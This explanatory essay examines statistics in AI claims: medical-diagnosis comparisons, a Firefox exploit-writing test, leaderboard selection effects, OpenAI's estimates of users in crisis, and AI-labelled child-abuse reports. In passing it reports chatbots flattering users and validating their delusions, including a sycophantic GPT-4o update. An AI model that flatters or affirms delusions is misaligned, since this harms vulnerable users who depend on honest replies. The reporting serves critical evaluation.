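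These are good reasons to keep the physicians off the open web, but they don't explain why Microsoft couldn't have provided textbooks and treatment guidelines on an offline computer, or let the physicians consult a specialist. The paper concedes that no one doctor can realistically be expected to master such a range of cases, and raises the question of whether AI should instead be compared with a whole hospital team. Microsoft set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

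The result shows that generalists working alone from memory solve about a fifth of some of the hardest published cases, and that the AI system solves most of them. It doesn't show how the system would do in a clinic. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

The right baseline for judging what Microsoft added is o3, the OpenAI model its system ran on, rather than the physicians. Nori and colleagues also tested o3 with a simple prompt.

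| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Microsoft's advantage (85.5%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 19.9% | +65.6 points | 4.3 |
| Best physician | 41% | +44.5 points | 2.1 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | +6.9 points | 1.1 |

Most of the advantage over the physicians came from OpenAI's model, o3. Microsoft's clearest contribution was to reduce costs. In a cheaper setting, its system was right in 79.9 percent of cases and ordered about $2,400 of tests per case, while o3 alone ordered $7,850 of tests for about the same accuracy. The paper's headline claim that the system is four times as accurate as physicians is based on this setting.

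Comparisons with people also depend on how much time and money each side gets. Anthropic gave its Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, scored by how much of the gap between a weak method and an ideal one they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent, but they worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. The budgets look more equal in money, since the agents used about $18,000 of computing, enough to pay two researchers $225 an hour for a 40-hour week. When a company states both the hours and the cost, as Anthropic did for its agents, readers can choose which comparison matters to them.

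### Exploiting Firefox with some defences removed

Anthropic argued for restricting Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing partly by comparing it with an earlier Anthropic model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control). Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

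The sentence that reports the 181 successes omits the number of attempts, but Anthropic gives it in the system card for Mythos Preview. Each model made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 starting points, so Mythos Preview succeeded 72.4 percent of the time. *Firefox 147*, an outsider's transcription of the system card's charts, has the same figure and puts Opus 4.6 at 0.8 percent, or 2 in 250.

The test removed some of the browser's defences, which a real attacker would also have to get past. The 72 percent is therefore not the chance that Mythos Preview could break into a Firefox user's computer. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws by the next version of the browser. Anthropic describes these conditions accurately. The system card mentions the missing defences where it explains the test, but Carlini and colleagues mention them only in a footnote, where a journalist could miss them.

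The comparison between the two models is still valid because both attacked the same weakened target, and later tests support it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview also led clearly on two newer benchmarks built by outside researchers, one of which keeps a browser defence in place. Anthropic has kept using the Firefox test, and its system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, reports a large lead over Claude Opus 5.

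A second condition affects the 72 percent more. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, whichever starting point the model had received. Anthropic repeated the test without those two:

| Share of attempts | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws: full success | 72.4% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| All flaws: full or partial success | 84.0% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
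| Without the two flaws: full success | 4.4% | about 0% | 0.8% |
| Without the two flaws: full or partial success | 85.2% | 7.6% | 12.0% |

The model was very good at recognising the two most useful flaws and fully exploiting them, but 72 percent is not the share of flaws it exploited. The result is still alarming, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. The 4.4 percent is a better guide to how the model would do after someone fixed the easiest flaws. A critic who quotes it should add that the older models managed less than 1 percent, and that Mythos Preview still got partway in about four out of five attempts.

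### Settings, error bars and rivals

The rest of the system card's cybersecurity section is short enough to check line by line. To interpret each score, a reader needs to know the settings and how much chance could have changed the result.

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. The tester also decides how long the model may reason, which tools it has and how many attempts count. Anthropic used the default temperature for these tests, switched off the model's extended reasoning and gave it a tool for thinking between steps.

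The number of attempts can change a score enormously. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a certain task each time it tries. If only one attempt counts, its expected score is 20 percent. If the best of eight attempts counts, its chance of success is

1 − 0.8^8 = 83%

Best-of-eight and single-attempt scores are both legitimate measures, since some tasks, such as hacking, often allow repeated attempts and others, such as surgery, don't. But a best-of-eight score for one model can't be compared with a single-attempt score for another. In one of their tests, Cheng and colleagues use best-of-eight scores for every model. The system card's scores for Cybench and CyberGym, two public collections of security problems, are single-attempt rates.

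On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 67 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 65. Each model tried 1,507 tasks once. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 1,507) = 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point

An error bar usually extends about two standard errors each way, so the score for Mythos Preview is 83 percent, give or take 2 points. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is 16 points, give or take 3, which is far too large to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 2 points, also give or take 3, so the test can't show which is better. With only 35 tasks, even the 16-point lead would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

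Cybench has only 40 challenges, and Anthropic ran 35 of them because of technical constraints. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts. This 100 percent isn't directly comparable with another company's score on all 40, because Mythos Preview would have scored 87.5 percent if it had failed the other five. The older models had 30 attempts at each challenge instead of ten, which makes their averages more precise but doesn't bias the comparison. Anthropic considers the benchmark too easy to still be informative.

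The same arithmetic applies to the test of research decisions. With 129 moments, the rise from 51 to 64 percent is 13 points, give or take 12. Mythos Preview is probably the better judge, but the improvement could be anywhere from tiny to very large. Comparing the two models moment by moment would probably narrow the range, but that requires the verdict on each moment. Error bars also reflect only chance, not whether a company tested its model on the right tasks.

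These tables compare Claude only with older versions of Claude. When a company includes rivals, readers also need to check which version of the rival it used. Chan did this for the release of Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Anthropic had compared the model's scores with those OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the improved GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found scores for both. Chan still thought Claude was slightly better in everyday use, so Claude probably did have a lead, but the outdated baseline exaggerated it.

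Chan found a different problem in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, when prompted to reason step by step. The rivals' scores came from tests without that prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent, and its lead over Claude 3 Opus shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4. The error on such a difference is about 0.7 points, so GPT-4o's lead exceeded the error only with the prompt. OpenAI disclosed in a caption how it had prompted GPT-4o, but did not make clear that the other models were tested without that prompt.

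A company may also prefer a comparison that makes its model look weaker if the test measures danger. OpenAI tested whether access to GPT-4 helped experts and students plan a biological weapon, and divided the work into five stages. According to Chan, the experts did better with GPT-4 at every stage, and the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, required much stronger evidence for each, and reported no significant effect. Statisticians take this precaution when someone runs many tests and might report only the results that look significant by chance. Chan argues that it made no sense here, because all five stages belong to one task.

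### Publishing the best of many entries

The most popular ranking of AI models, Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena and now Arena), lacked that precaution. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests, and a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51 percent.

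Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

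A company can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score has a standard error of about 347 ÷ √votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. A typical set of results, from lowest to highest, would be

1,190, 1,194, 1,196, 1,198, 1,199, 1,201, 1,202, 1,204, 1,206, 1,210

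The company publishes the 1,210. Every vote was honest, but the published score is 10 points too high, while a rival that entered one copy would on average get the score it deserved. The inflation grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best copy's score is too high by these amounts on average:

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
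|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the LMArena leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two scores' error bars overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher score and discard the lower one can rank higher through noise alone.

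LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the benefit. The paper's summary box gives a benefit of about 100 points for testing ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Both figures come from a simulation in which the versions differ in quality, and LMArena objects that the amount of variation is arbitrary. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table.

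When versions differ in quality, most of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 3,000 votes. The top score will be about 42 points above the average version, with about 38 of those points due to a better model and about 4 to luck. LMArena is therefore right that a large boost must come mostly from choosing a better version, and that helping companies find their best model is useful. It also says the luck fades as new votes arrive after the release. If the old votes still count, another 3,000 would cut the 4 points to about 2.

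But "better" here means better at winning votes on Arena. Meta's first listed Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement from Arena that Willison (2025) quotes. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the version that the public could download. More votes would not have corrected the first entry's score, because it belonged to a different model.

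The leaderboard's operators first replied to Singh and colleagues that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this reply disappointing. Luck can still raise the published score if a company tests several models and releases the one that scores highest, which the rule allows.

The rules have since changed, though companies may still test several versions privately. In May 2025 LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers any model that was tested anonymously before its release. It no longer sets a required number of fresh votes, and a score can now count as stable after as few as 1,000.

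Singh and colleagues had asked the leaderboard to go further by publishing every score, including those of versions that a company abandons, and by limiting how many versions a company may test at once, for example to three. Medical researchers call the selective publication of favorable results publication bias. The current policy doesn't require anyone to reveal how many versions a company tried. With that number and the votes for each version, a reader could estimate how much of a new model's lead might be luck.

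## ChatGPT users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. Journalists multiplied OpenAI's estimates by the number of users and reported that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The multiplication is correct, but outsiders can't tell whether the figure is high or low, how many of these people were in danger, or whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them.

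### People and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of users and of messages for three categories. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The numbers of people in the table come from applying the user shares to this total.

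| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

Gizmodo added up the three groups and reported "nearly three million people". But OpenAI says in a footnote that some users show signs of more than one type of risk, so the sum counts them more than once. The true total could range from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

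The share of users indicates how many people may need help, while the share of messages indicates how often the model has to respond to a worrying message. Suppose a chatbot service has 1,000 users who send 20,000 messages a week. If ten users each send one worrying message, that is 1 percent of users and 0.05 percent of messages. If one user sends all ten, the share of messages stays the same but the share of users falls to 0.1 percent.

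Together, the two shares give a rough idea of how much each affected person writes:

worrying messages per affected user = average messages per user × (share of messages ÷ share of users)

If the average user sent 35 messages a week (an invented number), someone with signs of psychosis or mania would send about 5 worrying messages, and someone with signs of emotional attachment about 7. These estimates are very rough because OpenAI rounds its percentages. A published 0.01 percent could be between 0.005 and 0.015 percent, so the 5 messages could be about 2 to 8.

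The formula doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI uses different definitions for users and messages. The share of users counts only people whose conversations include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan). Under the wider definition, the share of users would presumably be above 0.15 percent.

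### The missing comparisons

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites, as background, a National Alliance on Mental Illness report that 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide during 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but it doesn't follow that ChatGPT users are in unusually good mental health.

The survey figure is for a year and includes everyone who had such thoughts at least once in that time. Converting it to a weekly figure requires knowing how long the thoughts last:

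average weekly share = yearly share × (average weeks affected ÷ 52)

If each person had such thoughts in only one week of the year, the weekly share would be 0.24 percent, and if they had them every week, 12.6 percent. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15 percent could mean 0.15 percent a year if the same people are flagged every week, or 7.8 percent if no one is flagged in more than one week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the share of users it flags at least once in a month or a year.

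The two figures would still measure different things. People in a survey answer a direct question, whereas OpenAI can count only those who raise the subject with ChatGPT. Serious thoughts of suicide are also more common than planning, and young Americans are not typical of ChatGPT's users worldwide. A fair comparison would require asking ChatGPT users and similar people who don't use it the same questions about the same week.

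Even two yearly figures can mislead if they describe different groups of people. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with mental health concerns who use chatbots for emotional support, 94.6 percent of whom had received a psychiatric diagnosis at some point in their lives. In the past 12 months, 51.5 percent of participants had wished to be dead or thought about suicide, four times the figure for young Americans. The high rate reflects who took part and can't be attributed to chatbots.

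Reports of individual cases have no denominator. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, 102 of which clearly describe delusions. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only 5.9 percent of all 185 reports mention earlier psychosis, but some people may not have disclosed it. The reports are good evidence of what these episodes look like, but they can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many users had similar conversations and came to no harm.

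OpenAI also gave no earlier rate for its own users. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at the company, criticised the lack of historical comparisons in a New York Times essay that DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. OpenAI may not have had earlier figures. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company at first searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

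OpenAI might still be able to apply its current detector to older conversations it has kept. The most informative period would be April 2025, when it released an update that made its GPT-4o model much more flattering and withdrew it within days. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, quotes experts who consider this episode the clearest evidence that companies can shape users' beliefs. If signs of psychosis rose with the update and fell after its withdrawal, that would support their view, although the same pattern could appear if people confide more in a friendlier chatbot.

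The hardest comparison to make is with what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. Someone may turn to it because they are already in distress, so a higher rate of distress among users than non-users wouldn't show that it causes harm. A low rate wouldn't show that it is safe, either. OpenAI could randomly assign users to different versions of a model and survey them weeks later, but that would compare only the versions. To estimate the effect of ChatGPT itself, researchers could pay randomly chosen volunteers to stop using it for a month, though they would have to exclude anyone who might be at risk.

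### How often a detector is right

OpenAI finds these conversations with a system that flags possible cases. Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. The important number is the base rate, or how common a condition is in the population.

Suppose the base rate of suicidal planning is 0.15 percent, and a detector catches 90 percent of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other users. Among a million users, 1,500 are planning suicide, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags about 999 of the 998,500 others. The share of flags that are right is

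1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 999) = 57%

Small changes in the rate of wrong flags make a large difference:

| Other users wrongly flagged | Total flagged per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,450 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 2,349 | 57% |
| 1% | 11,335 | 12% |

A detector for psychosis and mania with the same error rates as in the first example would be right in only 39 percent of the cases it flagged, because the base rate is lower, at 0.07 percent.

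Wrong flags can also inflate the published estimate. In the first example the detector flags 0.23 percent of users, although only 0.15 percent are planning suicide. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

If OpenAI's 0.15 percent is the uncorrected share of users flagged, and its detector has the error rates in the example, the true share is 0.056 percent. That would be about 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.15 percent of users would produce OpenAI's figure even if nobody was planning suicide. If the detector flagged nobody wrongly but missed half the cases, the true number would be 2.4 million.

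OpenAI doesn't publish the error rates or say whether it corrected the 0.15 percent for those errors. It says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. According to the Pulitzer Center article, even members of the council that advises OpenAI on wellbeing don't know how the company arrived at the psychosis figure.

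Independent clinicians could estimate how often the flags are right by checking a random sample of a few hundred flagged conversations. Estimating how many cases the detector misses is harder. In the first example, it misses 150 people among almost a million unflagged users, or about one in 6,700, so clinicians would have to read the private conversations of tens of thousands of users to find a handful of missed cases. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from conversations the detector nearly flagged, as long as they corrected for the uneven sampling in their estimate.

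The detector's required accuracy depends on how its flags are used. Wrong flags do little harm to an estimate if analysts know how many there are and can subtract them, but a wrong alert to a parent or the police could harm a family. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy.

### Better replies, by OpenAI's standard

OpenAI published the October figures with an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT. It estimated that the update had reduced replies that fall short of its standard by 65 to 80 percent in everyday use. It also had clinicians rate more than 1,800 replies and ran automated tests on difficult conversations.

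| Category | Fall in unsatisfactory replies, everyday use | Fall according to clinicians | Automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The columns have different baselines. OpenAI compared the update with the August version of GPT-5 in everyday use and in the automated tests, but the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o, so their smaller percentages don't contradict the others.

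OpenAI doesn't give the rate of unsatisfactory replies before or after the update. A 65 percent fall could be from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. If each of the 1.2 million users flagged for suicidal planning received one relevant reply a week, the first fall would leave 42,000 unsatisfactory replies a week and the second 4,200. Dataconomy (2025) misreported the change as 65 percent more desirable replies. If unsatisfactory replies fell from 10 to 3.5 percent, desirable replies would have risen from 90 to 96.5 percent, an increase of only 7 percent.

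More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies or gave advice, but OpenAI itself wrote the guides that define a good reply. It used the same guides to train the model and to measure its progress. The improvement shows that the model learned to follow the guides, but OpenAI does not report whether users then felt safer or sought help.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people who each approved 70 percent of replies at random would agree 58 percent of the time, so the clinicians did better than chance but often disagreed. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these figures, which show that some "unsatisfactory" ratings are matters of opinion. The company doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

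The 91 percent in the automated test is a score on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* treats the other 9 percent as the share of cases in which ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help. OpenAI says explicitly that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary conversations. Suppose 5 percent of real conversations about suicide are as hard as those in the test, and the model fails in 9 percent of them but in only 1 percent of the rest. Its overall failure rate would be 1.4 percent:

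(5% × 9%) + (95% × 1%) = 1.4%

OpenAI doesn't publish the shares required for this calculation. Its standard also covers more than referrals, so a reply that includes a helpline number can still fail it.

OpenAI's choice of test cases also makes the older model look worse. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of prompts and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of prompts that the first model failed, the first would score 0 percent and the second about 90, although they are equally good overall. This could explain part of the jump from 27 to 92 percent on psychosis and mania. Anthropic's comparison of its models with researchers who were about to take a detour had a similar bias.

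OpenAI also discloses in the addendum that language models did the grading. The addendum includes two self-harm tests, on which scores rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent. Neither matches the rise from 77 to 91 percent in the main announcement, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the three tests are related.

Outside researchers have found improvements too. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, one of its labs, which had earlier worked with OpenAI, found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York, later tested five chatbots in conversations that became steadily more delusional. The Observer reports that GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe. These tests were also simulations, but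 OpenAI didn't choose the conversations.

### What has followed

Platformer praised OpenAI for publishing its estimates and hoped for updated ones within a year. Companies have reasons to withhold such numbers. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, and a figure of a million people with possible suicidal plans does not. Anthropic has published a much broader figure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes advice and companionship. Because this is a share of conversations, and most affective conversations presumably involve no crisis, it can't be compared with any of OpenAI's percentages.

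OpenAI's later announcements have not repeated the October estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gives a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new estimate of the share in distress. By September the number of weekly users had passed 1 billion. Multiplying that by 0.15 percent gives 1.5 million people, but this assumes the share stayed the same for a year in which both the models and their users changed.

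In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that "safe-response performance" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent. This figure seems to measure a rise in good replies, whereas in October the company measured the fall in bad ones, so readers can't combine the two. The May figure also comes without a starting rate. If 50 percent is a relative increase, safe replies could have risen from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, but the earlier rate can't have been above 67 percent, since the new one would then exceed 100. The cases were deliberately difficult, as they were in October.

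OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, in October 2026, lacked a comparison with conversations in which no break reminder appeared. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers stopped or paused within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they saw a reminder. Many of them would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group.

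On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described a test that did have a baseline. The institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers, more than 4,000 in all. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute considered necessary. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the alerts were active, but Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough.

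Like OpenAI's 91 percent, the Youth AI Safety Institute's result isn't a rate for ordinary use, because testers wrote the prompts. It does suggest that the alert system misses serious cases, and the institute has pointed out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how often this happens. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests.

Families have sued OpenAI over suicides and other mental health crises, and a California court has coordinated some of the cases. By April 2026, The Observer had counted at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. No court or regulator appears to have relied on the October percentages yet. They can't show whether ChatGPT harmed a particular person, but they could be evidence of what OpenAI knew about the scale of the problem from October 2025.

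## Reports of child abuse material linked to AI

In July 2025 news organisations reported a flood of child sexual abuse material made with AI. Most of the reports behind the story came from Amazon, which had compared its AI training data with a database of known abuse images. Amazon hadn't found any AI-generated material, and it later concluded that more than 99 percent of the matches were mistakes. Readers couldn't tell this from the published total, because companies used one label for several kinds of event and Amazon gave almost no information about where its reports came from.

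### One label for different events

US law requires online companies to report apparent child abuse material that they become aware of on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that makes them available to the police. According to Shehan (2026), a senior NCMEC official, the law doesn't require companies to look for such material or to include substantive information in their reports. A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report, so sending a useless report is safer for it than sending none.

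Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark reported files as AI-generated. NCMEC's technical documentation reserves the label for content believed to come from generative AI. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that companies in practice tick the "Generative AI" box for at least four things:

- images or videos that someone made with AI
- existing abuse material that a user uploaded to an AI tool
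- written requests for such material
- known images that a company found in its training data

A company can use a text box to explain which meaning it intends, but it doesn't have to. The label meant different things at the same time, depending on which company ticked the checkbox, whereas Google's descriptions of AI-written code changed from one announcement to the next.

### The published totals

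NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the yearly totals, and NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call* (2025) gives the half-year ones.

| Period | Reports linked to AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,835 |
| All of 2024 | 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 440,419 |
| All of 2025 | 1.5 million |

Journalists usually quote 485,000 for the first half of 2025, which NCMEC gave the New York Times in July. NCMEC published the lower number in September without explaining the difference. The lower number is also hard to reconcile with the companies' own totals, since Amazon's 380,000 reports and OpenAI's 75,000 add up to 455,000. Perhaps some of OpenAI's reports didn't carry the label.

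The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline. The 485,000 reports are about 7 times the total for all of 2024, while 440,419 is 64 times the total for the first half of that year. About 60,000 of the 67,000 reports in 2024 arrived in the second half. Amazon opened a separate reporting channel for its AI work in 2024 and, according to Pfefferkorn, sent 30,759 reports through it.

### What Amazon had found

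The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a republished Bloomberg investigation, reported in January that most of the AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon's screening of training data. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had compared a hash of each file with the hashes of known images. Amazon had set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything, and it acknowledged that this produced many false positives.

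NCMEC called the reports "inactionable". The reports contained little or no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC later told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the file or its hash. Other companies that screened their training data had sent far fewer reports, with more detail about the source.

Amazon replied that the data came from third parties, so it lacked the details that investigators need. It also told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024, and that it used a separate channel to avoid diluting its more useful reports. But NCMEC told the Senate that an Amazon representative had said the company intentionally designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's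 *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC also said that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so the two had plenty of opportunity to clear this up earlier.

Amazon then had people review the matches. In a letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) gave the results:

1,098,047 reports − 1,093,671 false positives = 4,376 confirmed

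Only 0.4 percent of the reports, or about 1 in 250, therefore concerned real abuse material. Still, the software wrongly flagged only a small share of what it scanned. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned "billions" of items. If there were two billion, the software wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,800, while confirmed abuse material made up about 1 in 460,000. As with OpenAI's search for users in distress, a low base rate meant that even rare errors far outnumbered the real cases. The reviewers' verdicts are Amazon's own, and they don't show how much the software missed. Comparing hashes with a list of known images can't reliably find new ones.

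Amazon retracted the false reports and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed material where it could. It was therefore able to recover at least some of the information it had said in January that it didn't have. NCMEC uses such addresses to ask websites to remove abuse material, and removal took an average of 2.6 days in 2025, so the delay may have left some of the 4,376 items online for a year longer than necessary. Police also couldn't use the original reports to look for a child or an offender.

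### From a label to a flood

The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), a republished New York Times article, presented all 485,000 reports as AI-generated material and attributed 380,000 of them to Amazon. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the Times published a correction the next day saying that the total also included attempts to create such material, but the correction didn't mention training data. Amazon's transparency report for 2024 had already said that the company scans training data for known abuse material and reports what it finds.

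NCMEC worded its September announcement more carefully, describing the reports as "related to" generative AI. But it gave no breakdown, and it quoted Shehan saying that its statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". Pfefferkorn found that the press release for a Senate bill had cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. In January 2026, MediaPost still described the 485,000 reports as AI-generated material, in an article about Bloomberg's finding that most of the material was not AI-generated.

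The total could support the claim that companies were sending NCMEC many more reports with an AI label, but it couldn't show that people were making more abuse material with AI or that Amazon's models were producing any.

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg published its investigation. She calculated that at least 78 percent of the reports in the first half of 2025 (380,000 out of 485,000) involved no AI-generated material. That calculation holds up if Amazon's account is right, but two other claims in the correction do not hold up. She first wrote that all of Amazon's reports concerned known abuse material, and added the problem of false positives in an update the next day. She also concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material, based partly on an NCMEC official's remark that companies other than Amazon had sent AI-related reports in "really,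 really small volumes".

NCMEC's later figures don't fit that remark, because the volume of reports from everyone other than Amazon wasn't small. Without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025. The comparable 2024 figure is between 36,000 and 67,000, depending on how many of Amazon's reports that year carried the label. The 2025 total without Amazon was therefore about 6 to 11 times the 2024 total. The official may have been talking only about training data, and more companies reporting could explain much of the rise.

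### The other 400,000 reports

NCMEC first published a breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), at the end of March. All the numbers are rounded.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 | 73% |
| Users altering or engaging with abuse files in AI tools, without text prompts | 145,000 | 10% |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | 133,000 | 9% |
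| Users attempting to generate material with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 | 2% |
| Training data at other companies | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 0.2% |

These categories add up to about 1.43 million, which leaves about 70,000 reports unaccounted for. Rounding probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since NCMEC wrote that the total was "more than" 1.5 million.

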